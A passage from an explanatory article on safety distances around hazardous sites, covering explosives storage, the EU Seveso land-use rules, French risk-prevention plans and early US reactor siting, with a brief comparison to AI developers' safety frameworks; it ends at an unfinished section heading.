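# Safety distances in hazardous industry and exposure limits for AI

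## What is an exposure limit, and why does distance work as one?

A safety distance is space that a government keeps between a dangerous site and the people or places it could harm. The usual examples are explosives stores, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. A safety distance is one kind of exposure limit, a rule that restricts what a hazard can reach, whether or not anyone has made the hazard itself safer. For example, keeping homes away from a chemical tank reduces the number of people a leak could harm, even if nobody strengthens the tank to make a leak less likely.

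The idea is old. Vretblad's *Are Quantity-Distances Narrowing in?*, a 2010 paper on ammunition storage, quotes a British Act that from August 1719 forbade anyone to keep more than 600 pounds of gunpowder in one place in London, Westminster or their suburbs, or within three miles of the Tower. Dealers soon got around it by dividing their stock among several small magazines, so Parliament passed a second Act that lowered the total to 200 pounds and banned this practice. By 1875 British law had a table that matched each quantity of explosive to a distance from houses, railways and highways.

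### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who study disasters split risk into three parts. A hazard is something that can cause harm. Exposure is the people, property and systems the hazard could reach if it got loose, and vulnerability is how badly they would be harmed if it reached them. The United Nations uses the terms in a similar way, and *Understanding disaster risk*, on its disaster-reduction website PreventionWeb, treats risk as the result of all three interacting. Exposure is the easiest of the three to count. *Exposure* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), suggests measuring it by the number of people or types of assets in an area.

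Suppose a tank at the edge of a town holds 60 tonnes of chlorine. The owner can reduce the hazard by storing only ten tonnes, so that no more than ten can escape. The town can reduce exposure by refusing permission for new houses near the fence. If the chlorine and the houses stay as they are, the town can still reduce vulnerability, because chlorine is less dangerous to people indoors. Utah Valley University (2017), in a report on large chlorine release trials, estimated that concentrations inside a building stay below those outside, and well below where indoor surfaces absorb the gas. A town whose residents have practised shutting their windows would therefore suffer less from the same cloud.

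Vulnerability also depends on who is exposed. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a school or hospital near a hazardous site as more sensitive than a light industrial unit, because pupils and patients are easier to hurt and harder to evacuate.

### Haddon's ten strategies

William Haddon, an American physician who led the US highway safety agency, included separation in a general theory of preventing injury. He reasoned that injury happens when energy reaches the body in amounts, or at rates, that the body cannot withstand, so injury can be prevented by interrupting the transfer. His 1973 paper listed ten ways to do this. The fifth was to separate the energy "in space or time" from whatever it could damage. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) reprints Haddon's examples: sidewalks, power lines strung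 out of reach, traffic signals that let pedestrians and cars go at different times, and the removal of the Bikini islanders before nuclear tests.

Haddon restated the list in 1980, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, to cover hazards of every kind, including germs, oil spills and even warlike governments. The table applies that version to the chlorine tank. The chlorine examples and the last column are illustrations, not Haddon's own.

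| Haddon's strategy | At the chlorine tank | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Use a process that needs no chlorine | Hazard |
| 2. Reduce its amount | Store less | Hazard |
| 3. Prevent its release | Inspect the tank for corrosion | Hazard |
| 4. Modify the rate or spread of release | Fit shutoff valves | Hazard |
| 5. Separate it in time or space from what needs protection | Keep houses away | Exposure |
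| 6. Put a material barrier between them | Enclose the tank in a sealed building | Exposure |
| 7. Modify its basic qualities | Chill the chlorine so that less of it turns to gas | Hazard |
| 8. Make what needs protection more resistant | Draught-proof nearby homes | Vulnerability |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage | Rescue and treat the injured | Vulnerability |
| 10. Stabilize, repair, rehabilitate | Long-term care for damaged lungs | Vulnerability |

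Distance and barriers both restrict what the chlorine can reach, so a rule requiring either one is an exposure limit. But a barrier is equipment that can crack, and the company that maintains it usually maintains the tank too. Empty land does not need that kind of maintenance, although somebody has to keep it empty.

Haddon added that such measures often work without a full understanding of causes. Evacuating the neighbours of a burning chemical plant protects them even if nobody knows which chemicals are in the smoke.

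### How harm weakens on the way

Separation in space protects people only because of attenuation, the weakening of a harmful effect as it travels from its source. Blast is the tidiest case. The pressure wave from an explosion spreads outward in all directions, its energy fills a larger and larger volume of air, and the pressure falls. For a chosen level of pressure the safety distance follows a simple rule:

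distance = K × (charge mass)^(1/3)

K is a constant that depends on how much blast pressure the regulator will accept. For inhabited buildings, NATO's ammunition storage manual uses K = 22.2, with distance in metres and mass in kilograms. Vretblad explains that this value corresponds to a blast pressure of 5 kilopascals, about a twentieth of normal air pressure. A store of 1,000 kilograms then needs a distance of 22.2 × 10 = 222 metres. A store of 8,000 kilograms holds eight times as much explosive but needs only twice the distance, 22.2 × 20 = 444 metres.

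The cube root comes from geometry. Eight times the explosive can fill eight times the volume of air to the same pressure, and a sphere of eight times the volume is only twice as wide. Official tables show the pattern. New Jersey's *Table 5.10 High Explosives* requires a barricaded store of up to 5 pounds to be 70 feet from an inhabited building, and one of up to 40 pounds to be 140 feet away.

The rule is less exact than it looks. An earlier American version, a table published in 1910, was based on a study of 117 accidental explosions, and it halved the required distance for any store behind a barricade, with no stated reason. In 1945 Colonel C. S. Robinson of the US Army found that the table underestimated the damage at longer distances. A safety distance marks the level of harm that a regulator has decided to tolerate, so people beyond it can still be hurt. A pressure of 5 kilopascals is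 unlikely even to burst the eardrum of someone outdoors, but it can shatter windows onto people indoors, and flying fragments follow different rules.

The wind carries toxic gas away as a plume, or as a single puff if the release is short, so the area that a leak reaches may change from one evening to the next. The concentration is highest at the release point, according to course notes from CSJMU, an Indian university (2021), and it falls downwind as the gas mixes with clean air. How quickly it falls depends on the weather. Calm night air mixes very little, which is why the 2016 guidebook for American emergency crews, as cited by Utah Valley University, gives distances of 11 kilometres downwind but only one kilometre upwind for a chlorine rail car that leaks at night in a light wind.

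Regulators specify in advance which accident to plan for. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* has companies assume the failure of whichever single vessel or pipe would send harm furthest, then calculate how far the vapour, heat or blast would travel before it became too weak to matter. This gives a single distance, which is convenient, but its reliability depends on the assumed accident.

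Distance also helps because the number of people inside a circle grows with the square of its radius. If 3,000 people live on every square kilometre around a plant, a harmful radius of two kilometres covers about 12.6 square kilometres and 37,700 people, while a radius of one kilometre covers about 3.1 square kilometres and 9,400 people. Halving the radius therefore cuts the number of people exposed to a quarter. The same holds for a wedge-shaped plume if the wedge keeps its shape as it shrinks.

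Houses in real towns are not spread so evenly. Halving the radius will spare few of them if most are close to the fence, and all of them if they all lie beyond the new radius.

Together, these two results suggest that reducing the hazard is a slow way to reduce the number of people exposed, at least for blast. Halving the amount of explosive shortens the harmful radius by only a fifth and, if people are evenly spread, still leaves 63 percent of the original number exposed. To cut that number to a quarter, the owner would have to remove seven-eighths of the stock.

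### Why regulators like distance

A safety distance works without anyone having to act during the accident, so a family that lives five kilometres from the chlorine tank does not have to remember to do anything. Haddon called measures of this kind passive, and contrasted them with active ones, which depend on each person's cooperation. Seat belts show the weakness of active measures. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) describes a television campaign for belts that did not increase their use at all. Car makers then fitted locks that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. People found ways round the locks, and only about half the drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the locks.

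Distance also keeps protecting people after the operator's safeguards fail. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, in the east of England, killed 28 people on the site and damaged property some distance away. The government set up an expert committee, and HSE's *About land use planning* quotes the committee's principle: "The overall objective should always be to reduce the number of people at risk". HSE applies this principle to residual risk, its term for what remains after the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

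However, safety distances are not completely independent of the operator's safeguards. HSE often considers how likely an accident is as well as how far it would reach, and any estimate of likelihood depends on assumptions about how well the equipment holds up. For example, where HSE has advised against building near a pipeline, it will reconsider if the pipe there turns out to have a thicker wall. Setting distances by assuming that the tank has already burst avoids this dependence but takes up more land.

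The third attraction of a distance limit is that outsiders can check it. An inspector, a journalist or a neighbour can measure the gap between a tank and a school on a map, without access to the plant or knowledge of how it works. Vretblad reports that authorities like the method because the answer is either acceptable or not acceptable. Technical staff tend to like it less, since they know how much a single number leaves out.

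The main drawback of safety distances is that they take up land. The post-Flixborough committee accepted that clearing all the ground around hazardous sites was not practicable. Britain is crowded, and factories, houses and schools have grown up side by side, often because the factory drew people there. HSE concedes that safety is only one of several things a planning authority has to consider, though it deserves great weight.

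### The operator's plan and the outside limit

Hazardous industries use safety reports as well as distance. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the current version of the Seveso rules on chemical accidents, requires the operator of a larger site to write a report demonstrating that it has identified the major accidents that could happen and taken the necessary measures. A public authority examines the report and can forbid the site to open or keep operating. Another article of the directive makes governments, rather than operators, responsible for appropriate safety distances between such sites and homes, public buildings and recreation areas.

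There are good reasons to have both a safety distance and precautions by the operator. Only the operator knows the plant well enough to find a weak valve, and only the operator can replace it. A distance doesn't protect workers on the site, and if it were the only protection, a careless company could stay careless. But the operator writes the safety report and profits from the plant, and if it has overlooked a possible accident, the mistake affects every precaution in the report. The operator also can't stop a developer from building 400 houses in the field next door. The pipeline operators' own association, UKOPA (2025), likewise describes planning advice to limit exposure around the site and a separate duty on the operator to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

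Keeping the two systems separate has drawbacks. *Implementing Art.12 of the Seveso II Directive* (Basta, Struckl and Christou, 2008) describes accident assessment and town planning as "traditionally independent domains", and European governments have had trouble joining them. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, the investigators' *Recommendations on land use* described the gap between the regulation of operators and the advice given to planners as a weakness and recommended bringing the two together. The investigators were probably right about sharing information, but that is not a reason to let an operator decide how much distance its own plant needs.

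### From tanks to AI models

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or other output on request. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps, such as sending email, editing files or running programs. A capable model is a hazard in the sense used here because it can cause harm, through misuse or its own errors. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models.

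A safety framework resembles the chemical operator's safety report far more than it resembles a safety distance. The developer writes it, and most of what it promises concerns the model itself. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, draws the same contrast between an operator's plan and a limit imposed from outside, comparing AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In the older industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. In AI, Behrens and Özcan found that private companies mainly governed themselves and that government oversight rested mostly on voluntary commitments. They wrote while the 2023 US executive order on AI was still in force, so their account of the law is dated.

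Governments could impose such a limit on AI too, but it is unclear what could take the place of distance. Most harms from AI do not weaken with distance the way a chlorine cloud does, so empty land around a data centre would protect hardly anyone.

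## How do the Seveso rules keep people away from hazardous chemical sites?

The European Union's rules on chemical accidents are named after Seveso, an Italian town near a plant that released a cloud containing dioxin, a persistent poison, in July 1976. More than 600 people had to leave their homes and as many as 2,000 received treatment, according to Christou and Porter's *Guidance on Land Use Planning as Required by Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1999), written to advise national governments. The first Seveso directive, in 1982, had no rule on land use. European ministers asked for one after the 1984 disasters at Bhopal and Mexico City, where homes close to the sites made the consequences much worse. The second directive added the rule in 1996, and the current directive of 2012 keeps it as Article 13.

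The rule applied to 11,059 sites in 2022, including power stations, fuel depots and warehouses as well as chemical works, according to the European Commission's *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). About 43 percent hold enough dangerous material to belong to the upper tier, where operators have stricter duties.

### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 of the European Union's Seveso Directive requires governments to control the location of new hazardous sites, changes to existing ones, and new development nearby that could make a major accident more likely or more harmful. Control over nearby development distinguishes the article from ordinary plant safety law, because a planning authority, unlike a plant's operator, can stop neighbours from building. Landowners who have never handled hazardous chemicals may therefore be refused permission to build.

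Under Article 13, governments should take account "in the long term" of the need for "appropriate safety distances", but the article sets no distance in metres. The words "in the long term" are a concession to the towns Europe already has. Nobody has to demolish a street because it is too close to a refinery, but planners are supposed to consider the missing distance each time they decide something nearby. The weakness is that there is no deadline, so a government can keep promising safety distances without ever achieving them.

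Where a site already has close neighbours, the article provides for the operator to take additional technical measures instead, so that the risk does not increase. In the chlorine example, the operator might put a sealed building around the tank. For major roads and railways, the article requires a safety distance only "as far as possible".

The article also requires planning and safety authorities to consult each other. Operators must supply enough information about their risks, and planners must have technical advice available when they decide, either on the particular case or as general guidance. Planners do not have to follow the advice. In Britain, which kept these rules after leaving the EU, the local authority can approve a building against HSE's advice, but must notify HSE first. HSE can then ask a minister to take over the decision, though it normally does so only in cases of exceptional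 concern. Irish planning authorities must also seek technical advice but make their own decisions, according to *Land Use Planning*, published by HSA, Ireland's workplace safety regulator.

### How countries draw the line

Governments can choose their own method. Christou and Porter left this choice to national tradition, but they expected broadly similar results in similar situations within each country. Three approaches have emerged.

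The simplest method is a fixed distance for each type of site, which a planner looks up in a table. This is quick and predictable, but it ignores differences between one refinery and another. Some of these distances have little to do with accidents. Christou and Porter describe zones that countries inherited from older rules on noise and pollution, and people sometimes assumed these zones would also protect against explosions.

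A second approach is to calculate how far the worst accident that the regulator considers credible would reach. The Dutch government's *Environmental Quality Decree* (2020) uses this approach to define "focus areas". The area for an ordinary explosion ends where the blast pressure has fallen to 10 kilopascals, twice the pressure that NATO's manual accepts at inhabited buildings. The area for a toxic cloud covers places where the gas would kill people indoors, but the decree caps its reach at 1.5 kilometres. Planners may still allow buildings in a focus area, but they must consider the chance that one accident kills ten or more people. They can meet this duty by keeping buildings out, protecting the occupants or limiting how many people are there.

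A distance based on the worst accident takes no account of how rarely that accident happens. The third approach does, by calculating individual risk, the yearly chance that a person who stays at a given place is killed or seriously harmed by an accident at the site. For a risk of death, the calculation looks like this:

individual risk = sum over all accidents of (yearly frequency × chance that the harm reaches the place × chance that it kills someone there)

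Suppose a chlorine tank bursts five times in a million years, the wind blows towards a certain house one-sixth of the time, and the gas would then kill an unprotected person there with a probability of 0.3. This accident contributes 5 × 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.25 deaths per million years. A pipe at the same site leaks 50 times in a million years, but its smaller cloud would kill with a probability of only 0.05, which adds 50 × 1/6 × 0.05 = 0.42. The individual risk at the house is about 0.67 in a million per year.

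The Dutch limit is one in a million per year, for an unprotected person who is always there. A line around the site, called a risk contour, connects the places where the risk equals that limit, and planners may not allow homes or schools inside it. The house in the example is just outside the contour, but if the analyst had assumed twice as many pipe leaks, the calculated risk would have been 1.08 in a million and the house would have been inside.

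The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Regulation of the State Secretary for Infrastructure and Water Management* (2024), a draft that updated the compulsory risk-calculation software, describes a test of the new version on 59 companies. At 19 of them the area inside the risk contour grew, although nothing at the plants had changed. The practical effect was small. Only one vulnerable building ended up inside a new contour, even though the researchers had picked 40 of the companies because the update was likely to affect them. Still, basing distances on calculated risk makes them harder for neighbours to check, because they can measure 300 metres on a map but cannot easily tell whether 300 metres is the right number.

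The Dutch decree combines all three approaches. It sets fixed distances for some activities and requires calculated distances for others. It also adds the focus areas, because the individual risk at a given spot is the same whether one person lives there or 400 do.

### A school and a small warehouse

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) draws three contours around a site, where the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" or worse is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million per year. These contours mark the outer edges of an inner, a middle and an outer zone. A dangerous dose would severely distress everyone who received it, put some in hospital and kill about one in a hundred.

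British and Dutch figures are less alike than they look. HSE counts injuries that most people would survive, which pushes the British contour outward. But it also generally allows for the shelter that buildings give, while the Dutch calculation assumes an unprotected person, and this difference pulls the British contour inward.

HSE then gives each proposed development a sensitivity level from 1 to 4, depending on how many people it would hold and how easily they could be hurt or evacuated. The zone and the level together determine HSE's advice. The table gives simplified examples from HSE's longer lists.

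| Level | Example | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warehouse with fewer than 100 people and under three occupied storeys | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| 2 | Between 3 and 30 homes at low density | Advises against | No objection | No objection |
| 3 | Day school on a site of up to 1.4 hectares | Advises against | Advises against | No objection |
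| 4 | Day school on a larger site | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

A company might want to build a warehouse for 20 workers on a plot in the middle zone, while the local council wants to build a primary school on a neighbouring one-hectare plot. A person would face about the same individual risk on either plot, but HSE would advise against only the school. If a single application covered both buildings, HSE would advise against the whole application.

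The council could move the school to the outer zone if the site were no larger than 1.4 hectares. Enlarging an existing school would also be easier. HSE treats an extension that adds no more than 10 percent to the number of people as one level less sensitive, so it would not advise against adding a few classrooms in the middle zone.

Small exceptions like this one can add up. HSE puts one or two new homes at level 1, so it does not object to them even in the inner zone. Its online tool cannot take account of earlier applications on the same land. Government guidance warns planners to watch for developers who divide a large scheme into pieces too small to trigger consultation, an idea much like the one London's gunpowder dealers had in 1719.

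The system has also changed after accidents. HSE's *Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites* describes an extra zone that HSE introduced closest to the tanks after the Buncefield explosion. The zone extends 150 metres from the walls built to contain spills, and HSE would advise against even the small warehouse there.

### When the town reaches the fence

These methods work best when the land around a site is still empty. Many hazardous sites were once isolated, but people have gradually built homes around them, a process called encroachment. The founders of the Slovnaft oil refinery, for example, built it at a distance from Bratislava in 1895, and the city has since expanded towards it.

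Two disasters showed that stopping new housing near hazardous sites does not protect the people who already live there. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede, in the Netherlands, killing 23 people and wrecking the surrounding streets. In September 2001 a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, in the south of France. The factory dated from the 1920s, and the city had since grown up to its edge. The Cour des comptes, in *Gestion des risques liés aux installations classées pour la protection de l'environnement*, puts the toll at 31 dead, 21 of them employees, and about 2,500 injured.

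France responded with a law in July 2003 that created plans for the prevention of technological risks, known as PPRTs. They apply to upper-tier sites that existed at the time. Each plan restricts future building around the site and can also apply to existing buildings. In the most dangerous areas, the authorities can expropriate homes and businesses, which means buying them even if the owner doesn't agree. In somewhat safer areas, owners can demand to be bought out or choose to stay. Further out, a plan can require owners to strengthen their buildings, for example by putting film on the windows to reduce flying glass in a blast.

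The law set a deadline of July 2008 for approving every plan, which was unrealistic because the government did not issue the implementing decree until 2005. By September 2023, officials had begun 409 plans, of which 379 were in force, one was awaiting approval, and the rest had been repealed or abandoned. Some delays have been very long. A court annulled the plan for a site at Saint-Genis-Laval, near Lyon, in 2018, and officials approved a new one only in September 2025, according to DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2026), the regional environment office.

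Few people have moved. By July 2023 the plans provided for expropriating 100 homes, and 81 of those expropriations were complete. The plans also gave the owners of another 262 homes the right to sell, which 145 had used. Business buyouts were slower, with 39 of 79 expropriations and 57 of 169 voluntary sales complete. Owners have six years to claim a buyout, and that time had run out for more than a quarter of the eligible properties.

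The state, the local authorities and the operator normally split the cost of buying property equally, with a cap on the local share once the total exceeds €30 million. By June 2022 the state had committed €114 million and paid €31 million, according to the Cour des comptes. More recent commitments in just two departments add up to more than that. The state has committed about €41 million in Rhône, and DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes gives €82 million for neighbouring Isère, of which €76 million has been paid. These local figures may not count quite the same things as the Cour des comptes total, but they suggest that it is now too low.

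Making the plants safer was often cheaper than buying the property around them. In 24 plans, the authorities ordered extra safety measures at the sites, which cost €364 million and avoided €1.5 billion of property purchases. This comparison somewhat favours the safety measures, because a plan may order them only when they cost less than the purchases they replace. Even so, it shows that creating a safety distance is expensive once people live on the land.

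The French plans also require owners to strengthen about 15,800 homes, more than 40 for every home marked for purchase or sale. For most households that have to act, the plans therefore reduce vulnerability to an accident but not exposure to it. This work has also been slow. Some 12,000 of these homes were in areas with a support programme, and owners had finished the work in only 2,581 of them by July 2022. A tax credit covers 40 percent of the cost, and the operator and local authorities together pay at least another 50 percent, up to a ceiling of €20,000 of work. But the owner has to advance the money and may have to pay the last tenth.

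Money can't fully explain why homeowners leave the work undone. In the chemical valley south of Lyon, a local programme pays the full cost of the work up to the ceiling, yet by May 2022 owners had completed it on only 1,329 of 5,477 homes. The hazard there is real. In December 2025 an accident at the Elkem plant in Saint-Fons killed two workers, as a member of parliament reminded the Assemblée nationale.

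The government has twice extended the deadline for the older plans, first from 2021 to 2024 and then to 1 January 2027. In *Maintien du soutien financier de l'État aux travaux prescrits par les PPRT*, a parliamentary question of August 2026, the MP Alexis Corbière pointed out that the tax credit was due to end on 31 December 2026, one day before the deadline, and that only a small minority of the homes had been strengthened.

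Local authorities see some benefits in the plans. Risques-Infos' *PPRT, les collectivités à l'heure du premier bilan* (2023) explains that AMARIS, an association of local authorities with hazardous sites, surveyed its members because the government had not evaluated the plans after twenty years. AMARIS's full report of the same title (2024) lists reduced risk at the plants themselves among the undeniable successes. The answers cover 36 plans, roughly a tenth of the total.

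### Can a new building go where old ones already stand?

If shops already stand inside the appropriate distance, a developer can argue that one more makes little difference. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such a case in 2011, in *Mücksch* (C-53/10). The German company Franz Mücksch wanted to build a garden centre in Darmstadt, near a chemical plant run by Merck. Other businesses already operated in the area, and German law entitled the company to a permit if its building fitted in with the surroundings. Permit officials therefore could not weigh the danger from the plant.

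The Court ruled that officials deciding on building permits also had to take account of safety distances, even though national law gave them no discretion. Somebody had to assess the risk of building within the safety distance, either when drawing up the area's plan or when deciding on the permit. National rules could not guarantee a permit if nobody had assessed that risk.

However, the Court did not ban all new building inside the distance. Authorities must consider the distance, but they may decide that other interests outweigh it. The judgment concerned the 1996 directive, but Article 13 of the current directive keeps the phrase about the long term that the ruling depended on. HSE only gives advice, but its policy is stricter on the developer's argument. Existing buildings closer to the plant do not make HSE any more willing to accept a new one further away.

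Land-use plans can conflict with risk assessments, as happened in Greece. In 2015 the country's highest administrative court revoked two building permits for homes in western Thessaloniki. The land was zoned residential, but a nearby plant's safety report placed it in a high-risk area, and the planning authority had ignored the report. *A Critical Review of the Implementation of the Seveso III Directive* (2025), which compares Greece, Cyprus and Slovakia, points out that following such reports strictly would block development across a substantial part of the city.

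### Plants that endanger each other

Article 9 of the directive covers the "domino effect", in which a fire or explosion at one hazardous site sets off an accident at a neighbouring one. Authorities must identify sites where location and the substances present could make an accident more likely or worse. The operators of those sites must then exchange information and account for each other's hazards in their safety reports and emergency plans. The article doesn't require them to move their sites further apart.

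The rule applies only to sites covered by the directive, which excludes military bases. In July 2011, munitions stored at the Mari naval base in Cyprus exploded, killing 13 people. The blast also badly damaged the neighbouring Vasilikos power station, which supplied about half of the country's electricity, causing power cuts across the island. Distance from the base would not have shown that the people who lost power were exposed to this risk.

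### Have the rules kept people safer?

The European Commission's 2025 report covers 2019 to 2022, when member states recorded 62 major accidents, or about one a year for every 700 sites. The accidents reported in that period killed 39 people on the sites and one outside, and injured 127 on the sites and 28 outside. The Commission concludes that the Seveso directive contributes significantly to keeping major accidents rare.

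A chart in the same report shows 24 deaths, not 40. The Commission's average of 22 major accidents a year appears to include near misses, since the 62 major accidents alone average between 15 and 16 a year. Some accidents are also missing from the figures, because countries may take up to two years to publish a report and investigations can last longer.

The single death outside the fence from 2019 to 2022 is weak evidence that safety distances work. The toll could also have been low because most accidents were small, or because the wind happened to blow away from people. Harm to the public comes largely from rare disasters like the one in Toulouse. If Europe had such an accident once every 20 years on average, there would be about an 80% chance of seeing none in a four-year period.

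The report gives the share of sites that had an emergency plan, were inspected, or informed the public, with a separate figure for each, but it has no figures on land-use planning. Nobody can tell from it whether Article 13 is reducing exposure without knowing how many people live within a given distance of each site and whether that number is rising or falling.

Comparative research gives a better idea of what planners do, but not of how much harm they prevent. *A Critical Review* rates Cyprus highest of the three countries it compares, partly because Cyprus moved a cluster of refineries and fuel tanks away from the Larnaca seafront after long negotiations. Cyprus also persuaded an ammunition manufacturer located among houses to cut its stock below the directive's threshold. In Greece, by contrast, a 2005 law let existing hazardous sites stay where they were for another 20 years, regardless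 of the local plan.

Slovakia's rules ban incompatible buildings from the innermost zone around a hazardous site and require any already there to be relocated. But the inner zones around the Slovnaft refinery seem smaller than those around similar plants, and *A Critical Review* suggests that officials drew them to avoid nearby homes. The evidence is limited, since the study covers only a few sites and relies partly on its authors' experience as planning consultants. If the paper is right, officials sized the zones around existing homes, and residents can learn little from them about how far an accident could reach.

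## How is a reactor's distance from people decided?

Nuclear regulators in the United States began with far larger safety distances than European chemical regulators use. The first large American reactors made plutonium for weapons on remote government land at Hanford, in Washington state. A running reactor builds up fission products, the radioactive atoms left when uranium splits. These keep giving off heat after shutdown, so the fuel can melt if cooling fails. Engineers had little experience of preventing this, and distance was the main protection for the public.

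The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power at the time, with advice from a panel of experts called the Reactor Safeguards Committee. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes the committee's alarm in 1950 at signs that a Hanford reactor could run out of control more violently than anyone had thought. A rule of thumb usually attributed to the committee's report of that year gave the radius of the area to keep empty:

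radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the rate at which a reactor produces heat, and it is roughly three times the power station's electrical output. A large modern reactor might produce 3,000 thermal megawatts, or 3,000,000 kilowatts. The square root of 3,000,000 is about 1,732, so the radius is 17.3 miles (28 kilometres). The circle covers about 940 square miles, nearly the area of Luxembourg. A government could find that much empty land for a few military reactors, but an electricity company could not find it near its customers.

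### How containment brought reactors closer

Engineers responded with the containment building, an airtight steel or concrete shell around the reactor meant to hold whatever escapes from the core. By 1962 every licensed power or test reactor near an inhabited area in the United States had some kind of containment. One was the 585-megawatt (thermal) reactor at Indian Point, about 30 miles from New York City. The 1950 rule would have kept people 7.6 miles away from it, but the edge of the company's controlled land was 0.3 miles away.

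Public safety then depended on the containment shell. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage if the emergency cooling and the containment also failed. The AEC polled experts and called the probability exceedingly low but, as Wellock notes, admitted that nobody knew the exact figure.

Labour unions went to court to challenge one of the closer sites, a reactor near Detroit. In 1960 an appeals court ruled that the AEC needed compelling reasons to license a reactor near a large city, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven to two in June 1961. According to *The PRDC in Court*, a chapter of Mazuzan and Walker's history *Controlling the Atom*, the justices avoided the question of whether the reactor was safe enough and left it to the AEC. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, objected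 that the AEC could put off its final safety finding until after construction, when "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". His objection applies especially to location, which nobody can change after the reactor is built.

### The three distances

The AEC had meanwhile been writing siting rules, and it published them in April 1962 as Part 100 of its regulations. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) defines three distances around a reactor:

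- The exclusion area is land where the reactor's operator controls all activities and can remove anyone. People may not normally live there, though a road or railway can cross it.
- The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area. People may live there, but few enough that somebody could probably evacuate or shelter them in time. The rule sets no maximum number, because that depends on roads, planning and where the homes are.
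- The population center distance runs from the reactor to the edge of the nearest densely populated place with more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and one-third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone.

A dose test determines the sizes of the exclusion area and the low population zone. The applicant assumes a serious accident and calculates the radiation dose in rem, a unit that accounts for how harmful different kinds of radiation are to the body. A person standing on the boundary of the exclusion area for the first two hours must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, the gland in the neck where iodine collects. The same limits apply to a person who stays at the outer edge of the low population zone until the radioactive cloud has passed.

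The AEC gave less attention to encroachment. It considered likely housing growth "to the extent possible" when it reviewed a site, but aimed for enough isolation to avoid any immediate problem. It hoped operating experience would later show how much isolation was necessary.

### The 1962 calculation, step by step

The rule referred applicants to a companion paper, usually known as TID-14844, for how to calculate the dose. That paper, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), works through an accident in which a major pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes and the fuel melts. Its method is easiest to follow for one reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts and one substance, iodine-131.

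The calculation starts with the source term, which is the amount, kind and timing of radioactive material assumed to escape. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that all the noble gases (krypton and xenon), half the halogens (mainly iodine) and 1 percent of the solids would escape from the core into the containment building, and that half of the iodine in the building would stick to surfaces. The material released from the core makes up about 15 percent of the core's radioactivity. The example reactor contains about 25 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, so a quarter of that, or about 6.3 million curies, stays in the air inside the building.

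In the paper's calculation, the building leaks a constant 0.1 percent of its air each day. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so most of it decays before it can escape. Only about 1.1 percent of the airborne iodine-131, or 72,000 curies, gets out.

The third step is dispersion, for which DiNunno and colleagues chose unfavourable weather. The wind blows at one metre per second, never changes direction, and mixes the cloud very little with clean air. Similar mixing conditions occur 15 to 25 percent of the time in most of the United States. For a person on the centreline of the cloud:

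amount inhaled = (breathing rate × amount released) ÷ (π × wind speed × sideways spread × vertical spread)

The two spreads are standard deviations that grow with distance. At 10.3 miles from the example reactor, they are about 410 metres sideways and 70 metres vertically. Someone who breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day would inhale about 0.00018 curies of iodine-131.

The last step converts this into a dose. Each curie of iodine-131 inhaled gives the thyroid about 1.5 million rem, so the dose is about 260 rem. The other forms of iodine raise it to about 290 rem, just within the limit of 300. The low population zone of a 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore ends 10.3 miles away.

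The exclusion area calculation uses the same method but counts only two hours of leakage, and it adds a check on gamma rays coming directly from the building. The better-known limit in the dose test, 25 rem, seldom decided the result. Parillo (2019) notes in *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* that this limit set the exclusion distance only for reactors below about 300 thermal megawatts with thin, unshielded containments. The thyroid limit set the distance for larger reactors.

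The table compares the paper's sample distances with the radius from the 1950 rule. All distances are in miles.

| Thermal power (megawatts) | Empty radius under the 1950 rule | Exclusion area, 1962 | Low population zone, 1962 | Population center distance, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 12.2 | 0.88 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.67 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 500 | 7.1 | 0.43 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
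| 50 | 2.2 | 0.21 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

For the larger reactors, the low population zone of 1962 reaches about as far as the empty circle of 1950. With containment, regulators could allow people to live on most of the land that the 1950 rule would have kept empty, as long as someone could protect them in an emergency.

In this model the dose falls with distance raised to the power 1.5, so the required distance grows with reactor power raised to the power two-thirds. Doubling the reactor's power lengthens the required distance by 59 percent. If the same pattern held for a 3,000-megawatt reactor, twice the largest in the table, its low population zone would extend about 21 miles.

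### How cautious were the numbers?

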